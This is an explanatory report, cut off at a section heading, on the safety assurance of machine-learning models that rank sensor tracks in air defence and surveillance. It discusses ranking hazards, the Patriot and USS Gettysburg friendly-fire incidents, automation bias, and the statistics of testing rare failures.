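# Safety assurance of machine learning that ranks sensor tracks in air defence and surveillance

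## How does machine learning rank sensor tracks, and what harm can a wrong rank do?

Air-defence and surveillance forces use radars, cameras and radio receivers to follow objects in the air, at sea and on land. A computer keeps a track for each object, a running estimate of its position and motion built from repeated sensor detections. Busy sensors produce more tracks than operators can examine, so the system sorts them by how urgently each needs an operator's attention, more sensor time or a response. This sorting is called track prioritisation. Engineers wrote the sorting rules by hand for decades, but some newer designs give part of the work to a ranking model, a machine-learning component trained on example data to give each track a priority score.

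Air defence protects people and places against aircraft, missiles and drones, often with only minutes or seconds to respond. Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) is the collection and analysis of sensor data about an area or a force. In ISR, the rank mostly determines which objects get a closer look. Little about military practice is public. Roux and van Vuuren (2007), in *Threat evaluation and weapon assignment decision support*, noted that developers typically keep the inner workings of such systems secret. No armed force appears to have published a safety case for a ranking model in service. The available sources are design papers, simulations, radar studies and press accounts of demonstrations. They explain how ranking works and how it can fail, but give no failure rates for fielded systems.

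As an example, an invented coastal site has one radar, one camera, a receiver for the position broadcasts of civil aircraft, and an identification friend or foe (IFF) interrogator. The interrogator sends a coded question, and a friendly aircraft's equipment returns a coded answer. On an ordinary afternoon the site follows 60 tracks, including airliners, light aircraft, a rescue helicopter and flocks of gulls. The ranking model puts ten on the operator's priority list. If the operator needs 15 seconds to point the camera at an object and recognise it, checking those ten takes two and a half minutes, and checking all 60 would take 15 minutes. A jet at 250 metres per second covers more than 37 kilometres in two and a half minutes.

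### From a radar echo to the operator's list

Suppose a propeller-driven drone flies low over the water towards the site at 50 metres per second. The radar first detects it 20 kilometres out, so it will arrive in just under seven minutes.

The radar transmits pulses and receives their echoes. An echo's delay gives the distance, and its change in frequency (the Doppler shift) gives the speed towards or away from the radar. Software keeps the echoes that stand out from noise and from clutter, meaning unwanted returns from land, sea, rain, birds or wind turbines. Small drones are hard to separate from clutter. Ahmad, Rogers and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Automatic Classification of Drones Using Radar*, explain that such drones can reflect as little as a bird, fly slower than 10 metres per second and stay between 30 and 150 metres above the ground. A radar sensitive enough to detect them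 will also detect many birds.

Next, a tracking program predicts where each known object should be at the next scan and attaches the detection that fits best. *Real-time threat evaluation in a ground based air defence environment* (Roux and van Vuuren, 2008) gives typical intervals between scans of ten seconds for a long-range search radar, two to four seconds at medium range and one second or less at short range. A fast jet moves 2.5 kilometres in ten seconds, and a sharp turn in that time can lead the program to attach the wrong detection. *A Survey on Detection, Tracking, and Classification of Aerial Threats* (Khawaja, Ezuma and colleagues, 2022) notes that drones flying close together are also difficult to track because the radar may be unable to tell them apart. The ranking model uses these tracks as input, so if a tracking error gives an object the wrong speed, the model uses that speed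 to score it.

Fusion then merges the different sensors' reports on one object into a single system track. At the coastal site, the drone gives no IFF reply and sends no civil broadcast. That silence is weak evidence, since a light aircraft without the equipment, a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder and a gull would also be silent. The system records the track as unknown.

In the arrangement Roux and van Vuuren describe in their 2007 review, an operator called the air picture manager maintains these identities and can change a track's recorded type or hostility. Typically, only tracks marked unknown or hostile go forward to threat evaluation, the step that scores and ranks them. This filter keeps airliners off the ranked list that the fire control officer works from, but it also means that a hostile aircraft mislabelled "civil" never gets a score, however good the ranking model is.

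The drone passes the filter and gets a score and a place on the list. The operator turns the camera towards it. If the site had weapons, the fire control officer would also receive proposals for which weapon to use and decide whether to order a crew to engage.

### Rule-based threat evaluation

Threat evaluation weighs capability (the damage an object could do) and intent (whether the people behind it want to do that damage). Intent is harder to assess because it can't be observed directly, and the clues to it may be spread over a wide area and a long time. Hand-written rules therefore mostly use motion as a substitute.

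The most common measure is time to the defended site. In *A Novel Two-Staged Decision Support based Threat Evaluation and Weapon Assignment Algorithm*, Naeem, Masood and colleagues (2009) draw a circle around each site, extend the aircraft's present course until it meets the circle, and divide the distance by the speed. They call the usual assumption of constant speed unrealistic and recalculate velocity at successive moments. Roux and van Vuuren describe a more pessimistic version in their 2008 design, which assumes that the aircraft turns towards the site as tightly as it can and then flies there as fast as it can.

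Ranking tracks only by their time to reach the site works badly. The drone approaching the coastal site would reach it in 400 seconds. An airliner at the same distance, flying towards the site at 230 metres per second, would reach it in 87 seconds and so rank above the drone.

The 2008 design also scores heading. It multiplies the direction of flight by the direction to the site, each written as a vector of length one. The product is 1 for an aircraft flying straight at the site and 0 for one crossing at a right angle, and the design scores an aircraft flying away as 0. The score falls slowly as the course turns away from the site. An aircraft 20 kilometres out whose course points 15 degrees to one side still scores 0.97, though it will pass more than five kilometres from the site. The closest point of approach, the shortest distance between the site and the projected course, separates this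 aircraft from one flying straight at the site much better. Yes-or-no flags can run beside the scores to alert the operator when, for example, an aircraft's speed departs sharply from its own average or the aircraft enters a prohibited zone.

A force that defends several sites must then combine the scores. In the same design, each site has a priority V, the priorities add up to 1, and an aircraft's overall threat value is T = V₁T₁ + V₂T₂ + …, where T₁ is its threat to the first site and T₂ its threat to the second. This formula can rank the clearest attack in progress below a vaguer threat, even when every term is correct. If a port has priority 0.9 and a bridge has priority 0.1, an aircraft that threatens only the bridge, with the highest possible score of 1, gets 0.1 overall. Another aircraft that scores 0.2 against both sites gets 0.2 overall and ranks higher.

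Other rule-based systems work with verbal categories. *Modeling Intelligent Decision Making Command And Control Agents*, a 2019 paper on air defence, combines range, speed, altitude, angle, target type and likely mission. It gives a low threat level to a distant, slow, high-flying reconnaissance aircraft of a less lethal type, and a high one to a close, fast, low-flying and very lethal aircraft on a strike mission. Users also enter a "conflict level", from 0 for peacetime up to 1, which changes the estimate of intent, so the same flight can rank differently if a user changes this setting.

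Researchers still publish methods of this sort. Sahni and Das (2026), in *A Method of Risk Analysis and Threat Management Using Analytic Hierarchy Process*, turn expert opinions into numerical rankings and test the result in simulation. Such methods are attractive because when a rank looks wrong, an engineer can find and correct the term that caused it, but the rules cover only the patterns that somebody thought to write down.

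### What changes when a model learns the score

In machine learning, a training program adjusts the model's numerical weights until its outputs fit a set of examples. Developers choose the examples and define the right answer instead of setting each weight themselves, and mistakes in either the examples or the definition can end up in the ranking.

Machine learning may cover only one step of the chain. *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj, 2026) trains four standard classifiers to recognise eight types of aerial target from short stretches of motion and radar data. When the classifiers disagree, the method assigns belief to a group of possible types instead of forcing a single answer. Hand-written rules then use the type and the motion to label the target hostile, suspicious or non-hostile. The method got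 the type right in 88% of cases and the intent in 93%. The intent figure may be higher because intent has only three classes, and mistaking a bomber for a fighter need not change it. Both figures come from data that the researchers generated because they found no public data set. These averages also don't show how many airliners the method labelled hostile, which a safety assessor would ask first.

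In *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense*, Palmas (2025) goes further and has the model learn the priorities themselves. In his simulation, four weapons defend three valuable zones against 50 attacking drones. At each step the model picks a drone for each weapon to target. It loses points whenever a drone hits a zone, in proportion to the drone's explosive power and the zone's value, and over 80 million training steps it learns to make choices that lose fewer points. Across 500 simulated attacks, the average damage was 40.7% of the possible maximum, compared with 52.1% for a hand-written rule.

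That is a sizeable gain, but learning may not account for all of it. The hand-written rule uses each drone's present position and explosive power and the position, size and value of the zones. The learned model also receives earlier positions, from which it can infer motion, and the aim and readiness of every weapon. A rule that also used this information might close part of the gap. More important for safety, every object in the simulation is hostile, so the model could not have marked a friendly aircraft as a threat. The attackers also do not adapt to the defence. The experiment supports the claim that a model can learn a good order for shooting at known enemies, but it did not test whether a model can pick those enemies out of ordinary traffic.

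In 2008, Roux and van Vuuren placed a third level above their flags and motion scores to estimate the probability that a given aircraft will attack a given site. They expected it to be more realistic than the simpler levels, but only for a force that knew a great deal about the enemy's weapons and habits. A learned model has to get that knowledge from its training data, and recordings of real attacks are scarce. Ahmad and colleagues identify the lack of large, representative, labelled data sets as the main obstacle even in the narrower task of classifying small drones. They recommend that a classifier report its confidence in every category and not just a final label, so that the rest of the system can treat an uncertain classification differently from a near-certain one.

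### Seconds in air defence, attention in ISR

In late September 2026, the Dutch software company Intelic demonstrated the use of AI in air defence by launching an interceptor drone at a mock enemy target over a disused Dutch airbase, Military Times reported. Its software, Nexus, combined data from several radars, sensors and cameras and identified the object as an enemy attack. A reconnaissance drone then used image recognition to confirm that the object was an enemy drone. A human made the final decision to launch the interceptor, but that decision rested on identification and confirmation by software. The company's chief executive said that the process could be fully autonomous, and that a commander sometimes has only a few seconds to decide whether to fire at a jet-propelled drone. The article gives no error rates and does not mention any civil or friendly aircraft that the software had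 to distinguish from the target.

Ukraine uses AI at a later point, on the interceptor itself. Varenikova's *Ucrania usa la IA para derribar drones de Rusia* describes interceptors made by SkyFall, whose AI system was trained on more than 10,000 videos of Shahed attack drones being intercepted. She writes that humans remain involved in the crucial parts of the work. Such training suits a model that recognises a Shahed somebody has already chosen to pursue, but it is poorer preparation for ranking, because a ranking model must also handle the many objects that are not Shaheds.

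In ISR, the model usually decides how to divide sensor time among targets. *Sequential Detection with Mutual Information Stopping Cost*, a 2011 paper on radar management, describes a radar that tracks moving ground targets. At intervals, a control program gives each target a priority between 0 and 1. The priorities must add up to 1, so more radar time for one target means less for the others. Each priority depends on both the threat the target poses and how uncertain its track has become. The radar looks at a low-ranked target less often, which makes its track less certain, and a program that ranked by threat alone might neglect that target permanently. Including uncertainty in the ranking can raise the target's priority again as its track gets worse.

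The same trade-off can occur in air surveillance. *Threat-Based Resource Allocation Strategy for Target Tracking in a Cognitive Radar Network*, published in 2023, computes a threat value between 0 and 1 from a target's motion and uses it to divide radar resources. At the coastal site, the scarce resource is the camera. In peacetime, leaving a track off the list hurts no one immediately, but the site gets no picture of the aircraft. If the same aircraft returns during a crisis, the operator starts without knowing what it is.

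### The hazards of a wrong rank

A false hostile is a friendly, civil or harmless track that the system or its operators treat as a threat. It can arise without any sensor fault. An airliner landing at an airport behind the coastal site approaches the site quickly while losing height, and most of the rules above raise the score of a track that does this. If the airliner's position broadcast drops out for a minute, little else lowers its score. At worst, a force shoots at the aircraft, as forces have done after misidentifying friendly and civil tracks. Less serious outcomes include wasting a missile or closing the airspace around an airport.

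A missed threat is a hostile track that ranks too low, or rises too late, for anyone to act on it. The slow drone could be missed because it scores low on time to the site and may resemble a bird in size and height. Air defence operators discover the error when the drone hits something, but an ISR operator may never discover it, having not looked at the track and having nothing to compare its rank with.

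A correct rank can come too late to be useful. A jet first detected 20 kilometres away and approaching at 250 metres per second arrives in 80 seconds. If the radar updates every four seconds and the model needs five updates before its score settles, the operator waits 20 seconds, a quarter of the available time, for a reliable rank. Bhutia and colleagues designed their method around this trade-off between speed and accuracy. It gives an early answer from a short sample, which may be less accurate, and refines the answer as more data arrive. An accuracy figure is therefore of little use unless it is reported with the time the model took to reach it.

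The fourth hazard is crowding, in which unimportant tracks push an important one off the list. Say the drone scores 0.70 and ten flocks of gulls score between 0.71 and 0.75. The operator's list shows only ten tracks, so the drone, in eleventh place, is left off. The drone's score may be sensible, and on a quieter day would put it first. Each gull score is only a little too high. A test that checks tracks one at a time could therefore pass all eleven, even though the list failed to show the drone.

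Crowding is likely in real traffic. Ahmad and colleagues studied a radar that covers a quarter-circle with a radius of 7.5 kilometres. At six sites in Britain and France, it formed on average between about 6,500 and 11,200 tracks an hour, with several hundred present at any one time. Almost none were drones. If 400 harmless tracks are present and the model overrates just 3% of them, those twelve tracks could fill all ten places and keep the drone off the list. A longer list would make room for the drone, but would give the operator less time for each entry.

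### Why a component that fires nothing can be safety-related

Developers commonly present ranking as advice. Palmas describes his model as decision support for a human operator. An Australian defence research report, *An Evidential Network Approach Applied to Threat Evaluation in Above Water Warfare*, describes a naval aid whose output the crew would consider alongside their own ranking. The model still needs safety evidence of its own, even when a human reviews its output.

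The operator can catch some errors. If the descending airliner is ranked first, the operator can check its flight path, point the camera at it and reject the rank. But nothing on the list prompts the operator to look for the drone in eleventh place. The operator also has too little time to check every track by camera. Eighty seconds shared among ten tracks leaves eight seconds for each, about half of what the camera check takes.

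Ranks can also directly determine how weapons are assigned. One common method, which Roux and van Vuuren describe in the 2007 review, assigns the best available weapon to the highest-ranked threat, then works down the list. When weapons are short, swapping two neighbouring ranks can change which attacker a missile is fired at. They add that naval systems often run fully automatically, so no operator checks the ranks before weapons are used.

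A component is safety-related if its failure can contribute to harm, even when a person or another machine takes the action that directly causes it. For example, a false altimeter reading can lead a pilot to fly into a hillside.

The people who approve a safety-related component usually ask for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The safety case for the coastal site would have to cover all four hazards, and the camera and the operator as well as the model. Certification here means any formal decision by a responsible authority that a system may enter or stay in service.

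Both depend on the operational design domain, the stated conditions for which developers designed the system and showed that it works. The site's domain might name the radar model and its software version, the kinds of aircraft and weather, and a maximum of 60 tracks. Evidence from within those limits gives little assurance about a day with 90 tracks or a month when migrating geese fill the radar picture and the incoming data no longer resemble the training data. Engineers call this change in the data distribution shift.

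## What do past friendly-fire incidents show about misidentified tracks and human checks?

The Patriot missile incidents of 2003 and the USS Gettysburg incident of 2024 show how a misidentified track can lead a crew to launch a missile, even when trained people are there to prevent it. None of these incidents is known to have involved machine learning, but similar crews would receive a ranking model's scores and check them with the same kinds of IFF equipment and data links.

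### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptor missiles at them. During the invasion of Iraq, its task was to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), an independent committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, noted that Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft. Its batteries could, however, defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmissions.

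Late on 22 March 2003, two Royal Air Force (RAF) Tornado jets were flying back to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. As the second began its descent, the Patriot computer matched its flight path to the stored description of an anti-radiation missile, and the Patriot crew's display showed such a missile coming straight at them. The crew sent an IFF query, got no reply, and fired. The interceptor killed both men in the Tornado.

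The fullest public account is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF's Board of Inquiry. The inquiry accepted that the crew had obeyed the rules for self-defence when they shot down the friendly aircraft. US Central Command also concluded that they had followed existing procedures, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

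One reason was that the stored criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered the many types available worldwide. The British inquiry called these criteria "very broad" and said they should be much tighter, based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, also told Parliament that the rules of engagement were too weak to protect a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed.

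Broad criteria catch more real missiles but also misclassify more harmless tracks as hostile. That may be a sensible trade-off for a battery that expects a heavy attack and has few friendly aircraft nearby, but in Kuwait, coalition jets were constantly descending towards their bases. Tighter criteria would also have been risky, because Iraq might have had a missile that nobody knew about. A ranking model trained on threats from around the world could repeat the mistake, and its developers might not notice unless they also tested it on the friendly traffic around the site it was meant to protect.

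### Two gaps in the IFF check

The missing IFF reply made a doubtful classification appear confirmed. Coalition aircraft used encrypted Mode 4 and unencrypted Mode 1 IFF codes. The battery could send Mode 4 queries throughout the engagement, but the Tornado did not reply. The inquiry considered a power supply failure the most likely cause and found that the cockpit did not display some such failures.

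The battery had no Mode 1 IFF codes loaded, so it could not query the aircraft in that mode as well. The inquiry judged that the missing codes made the accident more likely. But Mode 1 might not have saved the aircraft if the power failure had disabled its whole IFF unit.

Ground crew tested the Tornado's Mode 4 equipment before the engines started, and it passed. An RAF missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft logged no fault. Yet the inquiry found no firm evidence that the Tornado had responded to any IFF interrogation during the mission. The crew could use the procedures for failed IFF only if they knew it had failed. The head of RAF Strike Command later recommended an IFF check between each aircraft and a control authority after take-off, and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure.

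The Patriot crew also had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached their headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. According to the British inquiry, a wider view of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the track as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

Published accounts differ on how long the crew had to decide. The Ministry of Defence gives about one minute. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study of the Army's programme for fitting equipment to its operators, gives less than ten seconds. The two figures may measure different intervals. The difference matters because the British inquiry believed that if the crew had held fire, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew could have waited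 for part of a minute, but if it had only ten seconds, waiting could have meant losing the radar, and perhaps crew members' lives, to a real missile.

### The second aircraft and the wider pattern

Later in the campaign, Patriot classed a US Navy F/A-18 fighter as a ballistic missile, and a battery engaged it, killing the pilot. Much less is public about this case. The Defense Science Board cautioned that investigators often lacked the data to establish the exact causes of the friendly-fire incidents. Even so, the F/A-18 case shows that Patriot could mistake aircraft for ballistic missiles as well as anti-radiation missiles. According to Hawley, the Army had let Patriot's users keep believing that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles.

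The Defense Science Board counted nine Patriot engagements of ballistic missiles amid about 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties. It rated eight as successes and the ninth as a probable success. Patriot thus did its main job well, but friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, so even very rare errors were dangerous. Hawley reports that US units carried out eleven engagements in all, two of which hit friendly aircraft.

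The Board found poor IFF performance across the force. Mode 4 had already performed badly in many training exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had resolved to fix it. It also found that Patriot, the Aegis ships and the airborne radar aircraft could not reliably exchange tracks or match tracks of the same object, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's operation was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The Board accepted that heavy missile attacks would require such a design, but judged it poorly suited to Iraq.

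Hawley's study also reports that the Army had seen Patriot misclassify tracks in a series of operational tests before the war. Software upgrades did not fully correct the problem, and information about it did not reach crew training or operating procedures. The developers assumed that operators would make up for the unreliable classification, and nobody tested that assumption. Hawley lists more use of artificial intelligence among the technical remedies that developers pursued while the basic problem remained.

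Part of Hawley's account rests on classified inquiry reports that outsiders cannot check. He is also a human-performance specialist, so he might be expected to emphasize human factors. But he includes his own profession among those who missed the warning signs, and the Defense Science Board separately called for more operator control and changes to the software, displays and training.

### USS Gettysburg, 22 December 2024

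Twenty-one years later, the US Navy cruiser USS Gettysburg had a newer IFF mode, Mode 5, and Link 16, a data link over which ships and aircraft exchange their positions and other tactical information. It ran air and missile defence for the ships around the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea, where the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, were attacking shipping and warships. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, local time, Gettysburg shot down one of the carrier's own F/A-18 jets and narrowly missed another. Both crew members of the downed jet ejected and survived.

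The Navy released a redacted investigation report a year later. Its short summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), cites too little joint training, poor cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that people on the cruiser did not challenge the error firmly enough. The summary leaves out the equipment faults. Journalists who read the longer report quote its findings on those faults, which considerably change the explanation of the incident.

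*Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026) cites a logbook that recorded an average of eleven Mode 5 faults a day on the ship in the week before the launch. In the last five hours before the launch, the IFF failed five times, and the ship did not report these failures to the rest of the group. Investigators quoted in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describe out-of-date IFF returns on the display, missing Mode 5 returns, and IFF data that did not match the tracks from the network that shares radar data between ships and aircraft. An intermittent fault like this is harder to allow for than a dead system, because the display may look normal for long stretches.

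Link 16 was unreliable too. Air Force Times, citing the 152-page report, describes one outage from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m. GMT. During those hours, the carrier's aircraft made their first strikes on Houthi targets, and the Houthis retaliated sooner than the crews expected. Commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships, which surprised Gettysburg's captain. The group shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones around the time of the incident, according to a US official quoted in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. By the time the last jets returned, people on the cruiser believed all friendly aircraft had already landed.

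A new watch had just taken over in the ship's combat information centre, the room from which the crew follows tracks and controls weapons. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators did not know about the IFF malfunction. Gettysburg had also reduced its main radar's coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the engagement. The radar aircraft overhead also had radar problems. The crew may therefore have had less information about the jets' earlier flight when they had to identify the tracks.

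The last steps took about three minutes. In Shukla's chronology, the ship detected two incoming tracks at 23:23 Greenwich time, and the system showed both as unknown. The first was a jet that had been refuelling other aircraft and was descending through 2,000 feet at 300 knots towards the carrier. The ship's crew took it for a Houthi cruise missile. The ship announced over the radio that it was engaging the track, then fired. About 40 seconds later it fired at the second jet, whose crew watched the missile's motor burn out before it passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them.

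The investigators judged the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025). They considered it wrong given all the information available to him. They also found that earlier decisions, some outside his control, had limited his options, and that his team could not help him regain his grasp of the situation. Crew members throughout the chain of command had relied too heavily on what the ship's equipment showed.

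Air Force Times reports that at 23:25 the strike group's legal officer saw friendly symbols on a track that the crew had labelled a cruise missile, and that someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The officer supervising the battle for the group still gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. The ships worked under command by negation, which lets a subordinate act on the commander's general intent unless the commander forbids it. This is fast, but an engagement goes ahead if the commander has not yet understood the situation and so does not intervene. Gettysburg also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

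Navy officials told reporters in December 2025 that the IFF problem also affected ships other than the cruiser, and that the Navy and its suppliers were still correcting the software. TWZ quotes a figure of more than $55 million spent since the incident on faults in Aegis, the combat system that links such ships' radars, displays and weapons. The Navy also began 15 training initiatives. The officials gave no error rates from before and after the software repairs, so it is hard to say how much safer the repairs make the system.

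In March 2026 the United States lost three F-15E fighters over Kuwait, in what CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* describes as a Kuwaiti friendly-fire incident.

### Automation bias and the operator's trust

Automation bias is unwarranted reliance on an automated system. Hawley writes that people with this bias monitor the system less carefully and tend to do what it recommends. He traces the Patriot crews' bias to their training as much as to their own judgement. The Army drilled them in routines, often put inexperienced people in key positions, and taught them to react quickly and trust the system. The crews followed this training when the display showed an incoming missile.

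Gettysburg's system had labelled the jets unknown, not hostile, but the crew trusted that IFF and Link 16 were working. If both were working, a track without a friendly symbol probably wasn't friendly. Had the crew known that the IFF was failing several times a day, they could have inferred very little from the missing symbol. An operator using a ranking model could make the same mistake with a score. A high score calculated from a missing IFF reply looks the same on the list as one calculated from good evidence, unless the display shows which inputs the model used and whether they were working.

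Neither incident shows how strong automation bias is. To measure it, researchers would have to show similar crews the same tracks with and without the machine's classification and compare how often they fired. Studying only accidents also makes human checks look worse than they are, because when an operator rejects a bad classification and nothing happens, the case rarely leads to a public inquiry.

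A field test of Patriot after the war gives somewhat better evidence, though it was not designed as an experiment on bias. The Army had rewritten the software to deal with faults seen in Iraq. It also proposed moving firing decisions from two people in a van to a larger team in a coordination centre at battalion headquarters. Hawley's colleagues watched the test unit train from autumn 2005 to summer 2006, then evaluated human performance in the test. Simulated attacks on friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent", as were the conditions that lead to them, such as dropped tracks and lost network connections.

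Hawley does not count these errors or compare the new arrangement with the old one. The unit had also completed its training events without reaching the required standard, so the errors could have come from poor design, poor preparation or both. The test is still some evidence that a larger team and new software will not solve the problem by themselves. Hawley says the request to release the software to the force nevertheless left out most of the human performance problems.

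### Why a second look may not be independent

A human check protects most when the human and the machine can fail for different reasons. The Patriot crew checked the computer's classification by sending an IFF query, but the computer had already used the lack of an IFF reply as one of its criteria. The crew's check could therefore confirm the error without adding new information.

The invented coastal site from the previous section shows how much this can matter. Suppose its model wrongly ranks 100 friendly aircraft near the top of the list in a year. If the operator catches 90% of these errors whatever their cause, the operator misses ten. Now suppose 40 of the errors happen because the IFF equipment has failed unnoticed. The missing reply that caused the model's error also misleads the operator, who catches only a quarter of those 40 and misses 30. The operator still catches 90% of the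 other 60 and misses six, which makes 36 in all. An assessor who measured the operator's performance only while the IFF was working would have expected ten.

The camera is a better check here because it does not depend on the IFF. It can show the operator an airliner's shape even when the aircraft's radio equipment is not transmitting. But fog or darkness can make the camera useless, and the operator may then rely on the information that misled the model. Warning the operator about a failed input helps only if the warning is also passed on to whoever takes over at the next change of watch.

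### Errors at the top and errors at the bottom

The errors in the Patriot and Gettysburg cases were all visible, like an airliner wrongly ranked first at the coastal site. In each case, the display showed a friendly aircraft as an apparent threat, and the crew was looking directly at it but did not catch the error in time.

The drone ranked eleventh is not on the operator's list, so even a skilled, sceptical and well-rested operator might never examine it. Training operators to question the machine's recommendations mainly reduces false hostiles, because those are the recommendations they see.

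The site could have the operator occasionally check tracks below the list. Suppose the operator uses the camera once a minute to check a random track from the 50 that are off the list, without repeating any. At 15 seconds a check, this takes a quarter of the camera's time. The drone needs 400 seconds to reach the site, which is enough time for six checks, so the chance of finding it is six in 50, or 12%. If the sixth check finds it, the site has about 40 seconds left before the drone arrives.

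A simple rule could work better than random checks. The display could always show any unidentified track whose projected course passes within one kilometre of the site, whatever score the model gives it. It would then show the drone on its straight approach. It would also show some gulls and miss a drone that turned late, so the developers would need to test how many extra tracks the rule added and whether the operator could handle them.

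The same imbalance affects the records that developers collect. The system can log a correction each time an operator rejects a high rank, but few operators will correct a low rank on a track they have not examined. A log with few corrections could therefore come from a good model, an operator who trusts the model too much, or a model whose mistakes are at the bottom of the list.

### What operators can contribute

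There is still a good case for keeping a person in the chain, because people can use information that nobody has put into the model. The operator at the coastal site may have heard the rescue helicopter's crew on the radio, or may know that an airliner is late and has taken a different route. The Washington Times reports that the crew of Gettysburg should have known from "multiple data points" that the jets were friendly. People can also recognise that the whole situation has changed, for instance when a battery designed for heavy missile attacks is under a busy route for returning aircraft. The Patriot software had no way to stop applying its criteria in response to such a change.

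This is why the Defense Science Board asked for more operator involvement after a war in which human crews had fired both fatal shots. It proposed new displays, software and training, not just an approval button, so that operators could understand and control what the battery was doing. In a separate extract quoted by Hawley, the Board recommends that crews practise on confusing scenarios with surprises they haven't been told about. A crew that has practised only with correct classifications hasn't been able to learn what a wrong one looks like.

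A friendly-fire incident can also make crews too cautious. Shukla writes that after the Gettysburg incident the Navy sharply reduced flight operations and tightened its air defence procedures. A crew that has just seen a friendly aircraft shot down may hesitate over a real missile, so an evaluation should count the threats that operators wrongly reject as well as the false hostile labels they catch. Rules that require human judgement over the use of force do not guarantee that a particular crew will exercise it well.

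Time is the firmest limit on human checks. The British inquiry gives one minute for the Tornado, which would allow four of the coastal site's 15-second camera checks but leave no time to act on the last. Hawley gives ten seconds, and the operator could not finish a single check in that time.

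## How much can testing prove when hostile tracks are rare?

A ranking model can be right about almost every track and still raise many false alarms, because hostile tracks are rare. In the 2003 Iraq campaign, for example, there were nine ballistic missiles and about 41,000 coalition sorties. This rarity also makes the model hard to test, since developers need a great many friendly tracks to show that false alarms are rare and have few hostile tracks to show that the model catches threats.

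### How many alarms would be true

Suppose, for illustration, that a ranking model had scored that traffic and raised an alarm whenever a score passed a fixed threshold, detecting 99% of hostile objects and wrongly flagging one friendly sortie in 10,000. It would have flagged about 8.9 of the nine missiles and 4.1 friendly aircraft. Only about 68% of its alarms would have been for missiles and the rest for friendly aircraft, even though it classified about 99.99% of friendly sorties correctly.

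If the assumed false-hostile rate is one in 100,000, the model flags 0.4 friendly aircraft on average, and about 96% of its alarms are true. At one in 1,000, it flags 41 friendly aircraft, and only 18% of its alarms are true. Detecting every hostile track would barely change these percentages, because it would add fewer than 0.1 true alarms on average.

How much testing can prove also depends on what counts as one trial. The Defense Science Board noted that with 60 Patriot fire units in the field, the possible observations of friendly aircraft ran into the millions. If every unit had observed every sortie once, there would have been 2.46 million observations. An error rate of one in 10,000 per observation would then have produced 246 false alarms, while the same rate per sortie would have produced about four. An error rate therefore means little unless the test report states whether it applies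 to a sortie, a track or a single look by one radar.

Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, or one per about 20,500 sorties. The software could have misclassified aircraft much more often, because this rate counts only the cases where crews fired on a friendly aircraft after whatever checks they made.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model has probability p of wrongly flagging a friendly track, independently for each track. The probability that it wrongly flags none of n friendly tracks is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below p, testers need to see no errors over enough tracks to make this probability 5% or less.

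Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The numerator is about −3 and, for small p, the denominator is about −p, so n ≈ 3/p, which is known as the rule of three. Showing that the failure rate is below one in 10,000 therefore requires about 30,000 independent trials without a failure. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems by the consequences of their failures, gives the exact counts for weaker claims: 29 failure-free trials for a rate below 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%.

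The 95% confidence level means that a model with an error rate of one in 10,000 or worse would pass such a test at most 5% of the time. The probability that a model that passed has an error rate below one in 10,000 also depends on how plausible such a low rate was before the test, so it need not be 95%.

One error raises the requirement to about 47,000 trials. If developers correct the model after an error, they need to test it on new tracks, because a clean second run on the original 30,000 would mostly show that they had fixed an error they already knew about.

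Missed threats are even harder to test for. To show with 95% confidence that a model misses fewer than 1% of hostile tracks, testers need 299 independent hostile tracks and no misses. By the same calculation, Patriot's record of engaging nine out of nine missiles shows only that its miss rate is below about 28%.

The alarm threshold can also distort a test. In *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers*, Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024) studied software that estimates customers' ages at shop tills. They set the age threshold just high enough to catch every minor in the test, then counted how many adults the software would let through without a manual check. In air defence, this would mean lowering the alarm threshold until every hostile test track triggers an alarm, then counting the friendly tracks that also trigger one.

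This puts the more serious error first, but Ivrissimtzis and colleagues note that choosing the threshold after the test can make a system look more reliable than it is. It can also give one unusual case too much influence. In their simulated data, an outlier among 600 minors raised the threshold to 26.9 years, compared with 25.1 years for a separate sample of 1,500 minors. One unusual hostile track could likewise lower the alarm threshold enough to fill the operator's list with false alarms from gulls. Developers can avoid the first problem, overstated reliability, by setting the threshold on one set of tracks and testing it on another.

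### When 30,000 tracks count as 970

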